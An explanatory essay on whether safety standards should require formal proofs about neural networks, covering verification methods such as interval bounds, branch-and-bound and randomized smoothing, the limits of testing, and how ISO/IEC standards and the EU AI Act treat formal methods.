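# Whether standards should require formal verification of neural networks

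## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

Should safety standards require developers to prove mathematically that their neural networks have stated properties, or let them argue for safety with tests, monitoring and whatever other evidence they think best?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long used it on computer chips and conventional software, but its use on neural networks is more recent. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, trace the first method to a 2001 paper on networks with a single hidden layer, and date work on non-trivial networks to around 2017.

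A developer trains a neural network on a finite set of examples and then relies on it for inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that a change too small for a person to notice can flip the output of an otherwise accurate network (the altered input is called an adversarial example). Good results on the inputs tried are therefore weak evidence even about nearly identical inputs, which is the practical motive for seeking a formal proof.

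### Networks, properties and verifiers

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function called the activation. Verification research has concentrated on one activation, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes the whole network as a composition, with each layer's function applied to the output of the layer before. Once training has fixed the weights, a ReLU network is an exact formula, though often one with millions of terms, so mathematicians can prove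 things about it.

A ReLU is either active, meaning its input is positive and passes through unchanged, or inactive, meaning its output is zero. When the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and most verification methods use this structure.

A property, or specification, consists of a set D of inputs and a condition P on the outputs. The claim to prove has the form:

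for all x in D, f(x) satisfies P.

A proof requires exact definitions of both D and P, and nobody can write them for many of the things people want from a network. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. It should label dogs as dogs, but nobody knows how to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who did would probably not need the network. Other requirements can be stated exactly. A bank can specify that a loan decision must not change when only the applicant's gender changes. A manufacturer can specify that a compressed network must give the same answers as the larger one it replaces, over some set of inputs. A developer can specify that small changes to an image must not change its label.

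That last property is local robustness: the network's answer does not change when someone alters one given input by less than a set amount. Take an input x₀ and a radius ε (epsilon). The inputs within that radius form a ball,

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε },

and local robustness is the statement that

for all x in B(x₀, ε), class(x) = class(x₀),

where class(x) is the label with the highest score. The double bars stand for distance, and the choice of distance matters. If it is the largest change in any single number, the "ball" is in fact a box, in which each pixel may move up or down by ε. With ordinary Euclidean distance the ball is round, and a large change to one pixel uses up the allowance for all the others.

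A certificate is a verifier's statement that a property holds, for example local robustness within a given radius. A robustness certificate establishes that the network's label stays the same within that radius, not that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, so even an image that the network has misclassified can have one. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same label to everything and therefore receives a certificate at every input.

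A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network has a property or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it does neither before time runs out, the result is "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the terms this way, though usage in the literature varies. Neither property is enough by itself, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that always answered "proved" would be complete but dangerous.

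For safety, soundness is the property to insist on, and the field's annual competition penalises wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, a counterexample settles the dispute, because the organisers can check it by running the network on it.

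### A proof worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at least −0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the approach that requires the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second ReLU from the first gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper limit of 2 − 0 = 2 for y. The attempted proof fails because the lower limit is below −0.5.

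The attempted proof fails even though the property is true. For y to reach −1, the first ReLU would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and the second would have to be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. No input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic allows for the combination because it treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently.

Now split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative in the box, so the first ReLU passes it through unchanged. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is active as well, and

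y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₂.

If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is inactive, and

y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither expression can be negative while both inputs lie between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 over the whole box, which is a stronger bound than the property requires. The two cases cover every point in the box, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

Real verifiers automate both halves of this exercise. The interval calculation is the simplest form of bound propagation, a family of methods that compute guaranteed limits layer by layer through the network. It is fast and sound but incomplete. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that interval limits can be quite weak for networks in general, but show that a developer can train a network to make these limits tight. Whether a proof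 succeeds therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the network, and not only on whether the property is true.

Tighter methods carry linear formulas through the layers in place of bare numbers. In the method called CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build on in *Beta-CROWN*, the verifier encloses each ReLU whose state is undecided between two straight lines, one above it and one below. In the example, the undecided ReLU has the input z = x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, and over that range ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Substituting the line for the ReLU gives

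y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ − 0.5,

which is never less than −0.5. The linear bound therefore proves the property with no split at all, though only just. Had the property been that y is at least −0.4, which is also true, this bound would have failed.

When the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts and computes new limits for each, a method called branch-and-bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes case splitting combined with bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers. The verifier can split on the state of a ReLU, as in the hand proof, or divide the input box. In the example, a single cut of the box at x₁ = 0.5 is enough to make even plain interval arithmetic work. In the left half, the second ReLU is at most 0.5. In the right half, it can reach 1, but the first ReLU is at least 0.5.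 The lower limit on y is therefore −0.5 in both halves.

| Method applied to the example | Guaranteed lower limit on y | Is "y at least −0.5" proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the whole box | −1 | No |
| Interval arithmetic with the box cut at x₁ = 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds on the whole box | −0.5 | Yes |
| Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, then simplify | 0 | Yes |

The same procedure can also show that a property is false. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give an example using a small network with two inputs. The bound for the whole problem suggests a violation, but when the verifier runs the network on the suspect input, the property holds there, so this is a false alarm. The verifier splits the problem in two at a ReLU, gets a false alarm in each half, and splits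 each half again. Of the four resulting parts, it proves the property in two, gets another false alarm in the third, and finds an input that violates the property in the fourth. The search then stops, because one genuine counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

Splitting restores completeness, because once the verifier has fixed the state of every undecided ReLU, each part is linear and the verifier can compute its limits exactly. But the number of parts can double with every further ReLU. Much current research tries to reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, changed only the order in which their verifier visits the parts and reported speed-ups of up to 80 times on one set of image benchmarks. The speed-ups were largest where a counterexample existed.

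### Solvers, and why the problem is hard

In another family of methods, the verifier lists every condition that a counterexample would have to meet: the limits on the inputs, the network's equations, and the negation of the property. A constraint solver then checks whether any set of numbers can meet all the conditions together. If none can, the property holds. Bunel and colleagues stress that a proof must show that no counterexample can exist, not just that a search failed to find one.

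All of these conditions are linear except the ReLUs. Without the ReLUs, a computer could solve the problem quickly by linear programming, the standard technique for systems of linear inequalities. The obvious way to handle the ReLUs is to try both states of each one, but this can mean solving 2ⁿ separate linear problems for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems for 300 ReLUs.

The influential solver *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of those cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method of linear programming. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first lets the two be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two states only after repeated fixes have failed. In the experiments, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. On networks of 300 ReLUs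 from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, Reluplex answered all eight simple test queries, while none of the five general-purpose solvers tested answered more than three within four hours each. Today's leading tools mostly rely on branch-and-bound with fast bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, works this way and falls back on an exact solver for smaller networks.

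Such improvements do not remove the underlying difficulty, which is that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

The argument for hardness runs through a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the task is to find a way of making every clause true at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

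1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true, and 0 if all are false. A network can compute this expression for every clause and add up the results. An input that brings the total up to the number of clauses solves the puzzle. So a verifier that quickly decided, for every network, whether such an input exists would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, which complicates the proof. Katz and colleagues added an expression meant to rule such values out, but it fails to exclude 0.5. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) fixed this and another gap in the original proof without changing its conclusion. They also explained that once the correct state of every ReLU is known, linear programming can quickly solve the rest of the problem. The hard part is finding those states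 among exponentially many combinations.

Simplifying a network does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. They also note that smooth activations such as tanh raise a further problem, because the answer to whether exact verification is possible even in principle depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. The usual remedy is to allow a small tolerance.

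NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do far better on the networks people build, although size remains an obstacle. Still, nobody can promise in advance that a verifier will settle a given property of a given network in reasonable time. Any standard that requires a proof therefore has to account for "unknown" as a normal result.

### What the proof leaves open

The hand proof covers only inputs inside the box. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.3, which is outside the box, the output is 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, and the property fails. If x₂ came from a sensor that could drift below zero, the proof would stop applying just when the sensor was faulty. Certificates of local robustness cover much smaller sets, typically a tiny ball around one recorded image. Cullen and colleagues note that rotating the image slightly usually moves it outside the ball.

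The proof also does not establish that "y at least −0.5" was the right property to prove. If y is a steering command and the danger is turning too sharply in the positive direction, safety requires an upper limit on y, and this network outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Engineers choose the property by judging the hazards before verification starts, and no verifier checks that choice.

The proof also treats every quantity as an exact real number, whereas computers round. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can still fail to bound the deployed network's outputs.

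Finally, a network is usually one component among sensors, other software, mechanical parts and people. The property in the example is an open-loop property, which concerns a single run of the network without the machine it steers. A closed-loop property, such as "the car never leaves its lane", concerns the network and the machine together over time, as each command changes what the sensors report next. Closed-loop properties are closer to what people mean by safety, but they are harder to prove. Bournez and colleagues show that even when the loop is only a narrow ReLU network fed its own output, whether it ever reaches a given region is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Some current tools can still prove closed-loop properties over a fixed number of steps.

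Even a correct proof can leave all of these matters unsettled. The risk is false assurance, which means having more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports.

### Proofs, tests and statistical guarantees

A test runs the network on one input and checks the output. Bunel and colleagues recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and a small change to the example shows why. Three extra ReLUs are enough to subtract from y a spike of height 3, confined to a strip of x₁ values one millionth wide. Inside the strip y falls to −1 or lower, so the property is false, but ten thousand random tests would miss the strip about 99 times in 100. A complete verifier would find it, given enough time. An adversarial attack, which searches for failures deliberately, often does much better than random testing, but it can't prove that there are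 no failures when it finds none.

Tests can check properties that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a system recognises dogs in photographs that a person has labelled. If the system handles 10,000 test inputs correctly, and those inputs are a random sample of the conditions of use, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000. A proof about a box of inputs does not support such a claim, because it does not establish how often real inputs fall inside the box. The statistical claim depends on the sample representing actual use, which it may no longer do if conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs.

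Randomized smoothing sits between the two. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a new one, whose answer for an input x is the label that the original gives most often when random noise is added to x. They proved that this smoothed classifier cannot change its answer within a certain Euclidean radius. In the form that Cullen and colleagues give, the radius is

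r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the spread of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The theorem is exact, but the developer has to estimate the two probabilities by running the original network on many noisy copies of x. Errors in these estimates can make the certificate wrong, with a small probability that the developer chooses in advance. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover the original network if the developer deploys that instead. Smoothing is also slow because every prediction takes many runs of the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names this slowness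 as the method's main weakness.

In return, smoothing works with networks of almost any size or architecture, because it treats the network as a black box. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent of images. No other certified defence had then been shown to work at that scale. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of half the brightness range in one colour value of one pixel, or far smaller changes spread over many pixels.

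People sometimes use the same label for these different kinds of evidence. They call robustness "certified" whether it was established by an exact proof or by smoothing, and one tool in the 2025 verification competition included a method with only probabilistic guarantees. A standard that called for "verification" without defining it would leave unclear which kind of evidence was required.

### The vocabulary of standards

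A standard can contain requirements, recommendations and permissions. A requirement is a provision that a developer must meet to claim conformity with the standard. A recommendation names a preferred course of action but is not needed for conformity, and a permission states that a course of action is acceptable. The drafting rules of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC express these with the verbs "shall", "should" and "may". A developer without a proof would fail to conform if the provision were "The developer shall prove local robustness", but could still conform if it were "the developer may use formal verification as evidence of robustness".

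A standard that requires a proof must also restrict which properties developers can choose to prove. Otherwise, a developer could comply with almost no effort. For the example network, one pass of interval arithmetic is enough to prove that the output is never less than −1. The drafters have to specify the input set, the condition and the radius themselves, or set rules for how developers must choose and justify them.

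The main alternative to prescribing a method is a goal-based standard, which specifies what developers must show and lets them choose how to show it. Developers often respond with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A formal proof supports one claim among many in a safety case, such as "for sensor readings in this range, the controller never commands a turn of more than this many degrees". Other evidence has to show that the readings stay in that range and that a turn within the limit is safe.

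## What standards and regulators ask for now

None of the main standards and laws written for AI requires a developer to prove anything about a neural network. Several mention formal verification, and one international standard is entirely about it, but they treat it as optional. The closest any of them comes to a requirement is a recommendation in that standard, which does not make a proof mandatory.

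### The international standard on formal methods

In August 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks: Methodology for the use of formal methods*. The 23-page first edition was still current in July 2026. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, but not which networks need a proof or how much robustness is enough.

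Supporters of compulsory proofs are most likely to quote the introduction's statement that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". That is correct for continuous inputs. But the next sentence describes formal methods as "complementary to other methods", a way to increase trust in a network's robustness. The document also acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with large networks, and it lists an inconclusive result as a possible outcome, alongside a proof and a counterexample.

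One of the four properties the document covers is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a stated domain. Local robustness is stability over a very small domain. In the document's example, a network should still label an image of a car as a car after the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A developer can ask whether the output varies by less than a given threshold (a closed question) or what the largest domain is over which the output is stable (an open question).

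Sensitivity is how much a network's output varies when its inputs change. It suits networks that produce a quantity instead of a label. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of an insulin pump, whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits however the readings vary.

Relevance concerns how much each input influences the output compared with the other inputs. It is useful when a person could do the same task and wants to check that the network relied on the right factors. A person still has to judge which factors are right. A companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), acknowledges that this judgement is subjective.

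Reachability is whether an agent controlled by the network can enter a given set of states, which may be goals or failures. It is the only closed-loop property of the four, and the one for which sampling is weakest. According to the companion standard, statistical methods can miss some action sequences that lead to those states, and the probability of having missed one is hard to estimate.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 contains requirements, worded with "shall", on how to carry out or report an assessment, but they leave the developer to decide whether to attempt a proof. A developer who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must express a stability property. The criterion for judging that property must define the inputs, the outputs and the expected property. A developer who uses the criterion to compare two networks must make sure that they perform the same task, with the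 same domain and objective.

The drafters go further by recommending a stability criterion for any decision-making process that a neural network handles, such as classification. They define such a criterion as one that establishes whether a stability property holds throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". Only a proof can establish that unless the domain is small enough to test exhaustively, which it usually is not. Yet the drafters do not recommend formal methods, and write only that a developer "can" use them to check the criterion.

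The wording also became a little weaker during drafting. The introduction to the 2022 draft included a sentence promising "recommendations and requirements on the use of formal methods". ISO/IEC cut that sentence from the published edition but kept the individual requirements. Some other edits look like mistakes. The draft defined a "model" as a "formal expression of a theory", but the published text gives this definition for "model checking", which is a verification technique. The published note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes in its input, which reverses the draft. Such errors do little harm in a guide to methods, but they could cause disputes if a regulator or a court had to apply the text.

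### How a methodology standard comes to bind

International standards are voluntary. A developer has to follow ISO/IEC 24029-2 only if a law, a contract or another standard requires it. For example, a hospital buying a network to read scans could require the supplier in the contract to assess the network's robustness according to the standard. The standard's "shall" clauses would then bind the supplier. The hospital would still have to specify the property, the domain and the threshold itself.

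ISO/IEC 24029-3, the companion standard on statistical methods, draws on ISO/IEC 24029-2 without making its methods compulsory. ISO/IEC circulated a draft in December 2025 that lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a normative reference, which means that some or all of the older document's content counts as requirements of the newer one. But the draft mostly cites it for further detail, such as how a change in numerical precision at deployment can affect robustness. The assessment itself is statistical. The developer must set and justify a threshold in advance, such as a maximum rate of failed tests, and the network counts as robust in that respect if it does better than the threshold. The draft says that its statistical approaches are not sound, but that they are useful because they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples.

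### Other technical standards

ISO and IEC are also preparing a broader document, TS 42119-3, on checking whether AI systems meet their specifications and their users' needs. The version that went to a vote in mid-2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), lists formal methods alongside simulation and "evaluation", a group of techniques that includes benchmarking and statistical analysis. Organisations can use one or more of these to complement testing, but the draft recommends simulation for AI that controls physical machinery, such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots.

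The draft also advises developers whose solver can neither prove nor disprove a property to strengthen the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both, and try again. Strengthening the input condition means the proof covers fewer inputs. This is reasonable when an engineer is exploring what a network can guarantee. But if a rule required only a finished proof, a developer could keep shrinking the input set until the proof succeeded.

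The committee withdrew this draft in October 2025. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026, and it was still a draft in August. Its companion on testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), was published in November 2025 and does set requirements for testing AI.

Functional safety, the engineering discipline that covers systems such as emergency shutdowns, has its own AI documents. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report from January 2024, and technical reports cannot contain requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, could contain them, but Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the series as still under development in July 2026. The older IEC 61508, written for conventional electronics and software, recommends formal methods for certain critical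 systems.

Industry-specific documents also leave the choice of method open. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treated formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's "acceptable means of compliance" are not binding, so an applicant can propose other means.

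For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has developers argue that the AI system is safe and support that argument with evidence. It does not generally require a formal proof. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is goal-based, meaning it requires a safety case but lets developers choose most of the methods used to support it.

### The EU AI Act

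The European Union's AI Act is the law most likely to turn a technical standard into a practical obligation. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools and safety components in regulated products. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist manipulation by outsiders. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples.

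Article 15 does not mention formal methods or proofs. The technique it names for achieving robustness is redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, and this is optional. The Act also tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. A developer could offer a proof as part of the evidence, but nothing in the article ranks it above good test results.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties follow in August 2028.

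The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following it is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't must show compliance another way. Many companies would therefore treat proof as compulsory if a harmonised standard contained the words "shall prove local robustness".

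No harmonised standard on robustness exists yet, and work on one has recently started over. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in EN 18229-2, and the Serbian standards institute (ISS) closed comments on that draft in January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). By July, Portail Qualité listed EN 18229-2 as a transparency standard and included no robustness standard among the major projects. The project page of the German standards institute, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework — Part 5*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on a separate robustness standard, EN 18229-5.

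The new standard might offer developers a range of technical options to assess in light of a system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission recognised the need for such a range in its request, and that the standards planned at that time were less detailed. The paper argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. A range of methods fits that view better than one compulsory proof, though the drafters could still make a proof compulsory for a narrow class of systems.

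Anyone who wants the robustness standard to require proofs may have little time to make the case. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure to speed up the AI Act standards. Under it, a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If they use this measure for the robustness standard, it would be wise to get the requirement into the draft before the enquiry opens.

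A cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along and went to public enquiry in May 2026. Its scope, as set out in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, includes adversarial examples and objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is good enough, but does not single out formal verification.

Until the robustness standard is available, developers have to rely on guidance that is not legally binding, such as AESIA's. AESIA says that developers of high-risk systems must verify both local and global robustness, and defines global robustness as a guarantee over all possible inputs. Its guide does not require a proof, although that definition, read alone, seems to call for one. Developers can plan their assessment around statistical, formal or empirical methods, and AESIA expects most to combine them. In one of the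 guide's worked examples, a company building a system that recommends employees for promotion finds that no suitable formal method is feasible, and uses statistical and empirical methods instead. In another, the developer of a system that sorts genuine complaints from false ones tests its stability near known inputs by randomly changing 5 per cent of the words in sample complaints.

The table sets out how strongly each document asks for formal verification.

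| Document | Date and status | Content on formal methods | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published August 2023 | How to select, apply and manage them; recommends a stability criterion for decision-making networks | Option, with a recommendation that often points towards a proof |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, December 2025 | Refers to 24029-2; its own methods are statistical | Option |
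| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | First draft 2025; second draft February 2026 | Formal methods, simulation, evaluation or any combination (2025 draft) | Option |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | A technical report, so informative only | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | In development, July 2026 | No published text | None yet |
| EASA proposals | Concept paper 2024; consultation November 2025 | One possible means of showing stability and robustness (2024 paper) | Option |
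| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Safety argument with supporting evidence | Option |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020 | Safety case, with most methods left to the developer | Option |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In law since 2024; main high-risk duties from December 2027 | None | Silence |
| EN 18229-5 (robustness) | Project began August 2026 | No published text | None yet |
| prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | Public enquiry from May 2026 | None in its stated scope | Silence in the scope |
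| AESIA guide | Revised December 2025; not binding | Statistical, formal or empirical methods | Option |

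## The case for requiring proofs

No AI standard requires a proof today, and few people argue outright that one should. Many more argue that tests are too weak for dangerous applications, or that safe AI should rest on formal methods, but then ask for research money or don't discuss regulation. Their work still supplies most of the premises needed to argue for a compulsory rule. Some concern the evidence that a proof gives about a single network, and others the market in which developers compete.

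### What testing cannot show

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls standard testing "fundamentally insufficient" for aviation, driving and medicine because each test covers only one input.

Testers can answer that they only need to show that failures are rare. But suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does so, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. Those are the rates above

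ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n per hour.

To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, a system has to run for about 3 billion hours without failing.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
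| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running ten copies would expect to wait 114,155 years to see one failure.

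They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the extrapolation implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they fail together is tiny, because their small failure probabilities multiply. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

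Other software reliability specialists agree about the limits of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, although it highly recommends such testing for validating the most critical software.

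This argument depends on how low the failure rate has to be. If one failure in 100,000 hours is tolerable, testing 1,000 units can supply the evidence in under two weeks. The argument also depends on how often the system runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ target if it handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A network that advises on loans is closer to that case than to a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

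The weakness of tests also does not establish that proofs do better. Butler and Finelli wrote that no experiment could settle whether formal verification works better than redundant versions at such low failure rates, and that engineers would have to choose by extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning. Johnson and Butler took a firmer position in *Design for Validation*, writing that life-critical use of computers "demands" formal mathematical validation, but that this is tractable only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

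### Having to write the property down

A developer who must give a regulator a proof first has to decide exactly what the network must do. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a network that steers an autonomous machine. The input set describes situations in which the machine is near an obstacle, and the condition specifies the action the machine must avoid. To write this down, an engineer has to decide how near is too near and which commands are dangerous at that distance. A developer can report 99 per cent accuracy on recorded journeys without deciding either.

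A written property also gives outsiders something definite to dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper co-written by the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, compares this with other safety-critical industries. In those industries, a developer must state every assumption behind the claim that a system's risk is acceptable, and the regulator can challenge each one. The paper also points out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they cannot do so for its parts. Nobody can define a correct pedestrian detector mathematically, but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to formalise.

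Much of this benefit comes from writing the property down, and would remain even if the proof failed. A standard could therefore achieve it with less work by requiring a precise specification and letting developers test against it. The argument supports compulsory proof only if developers would otherwise write vague specifications, or write precise ones and ignore them. It also assumes that developers who have to prove a property won't favour those that are easy to prove.

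### Ending the cycle of attack and patch

For a decade, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples and others have broken them with stronger attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certificates can end this cycle. Testing a network with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, which a later attack may lower. A certificate covers every attack that stays inside a ball around the input, defined using one of the ℓp family of distances, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

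Mangal and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about accuracy. Their measure, verified robust accuracy, is the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and certified within a radius ε. They assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters the true label. An attacker who stays within the radius then cannot push the network's accuracy below that share. The developer has to estimate the share from a sample. If 60 per cent of 10,000 random test images are correct and certified, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 95 per cent confidence that the share for new images from the same source is at least 58.8 per cent.

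A developer can also certify each input as it arrives and have the system refuse to answer when the check fails. Any answer it gives is then the one it would have given for the unaltered input. An attacker can still cause refusals, which may be serious in a moving car.

Live checks have to be fast. Mangal and colleagues recommend training the network so that its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly its outputs can change as the input changes, is small and easy to bound. The check then takes little more than dividing the gap between the two highest scores by that constant. In 2021, verifying even a small network not trained for this could take up to five minutes per image. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when developers build it into training. A rule that followed their advice would affect training and could not work simply as an inspection at the end.

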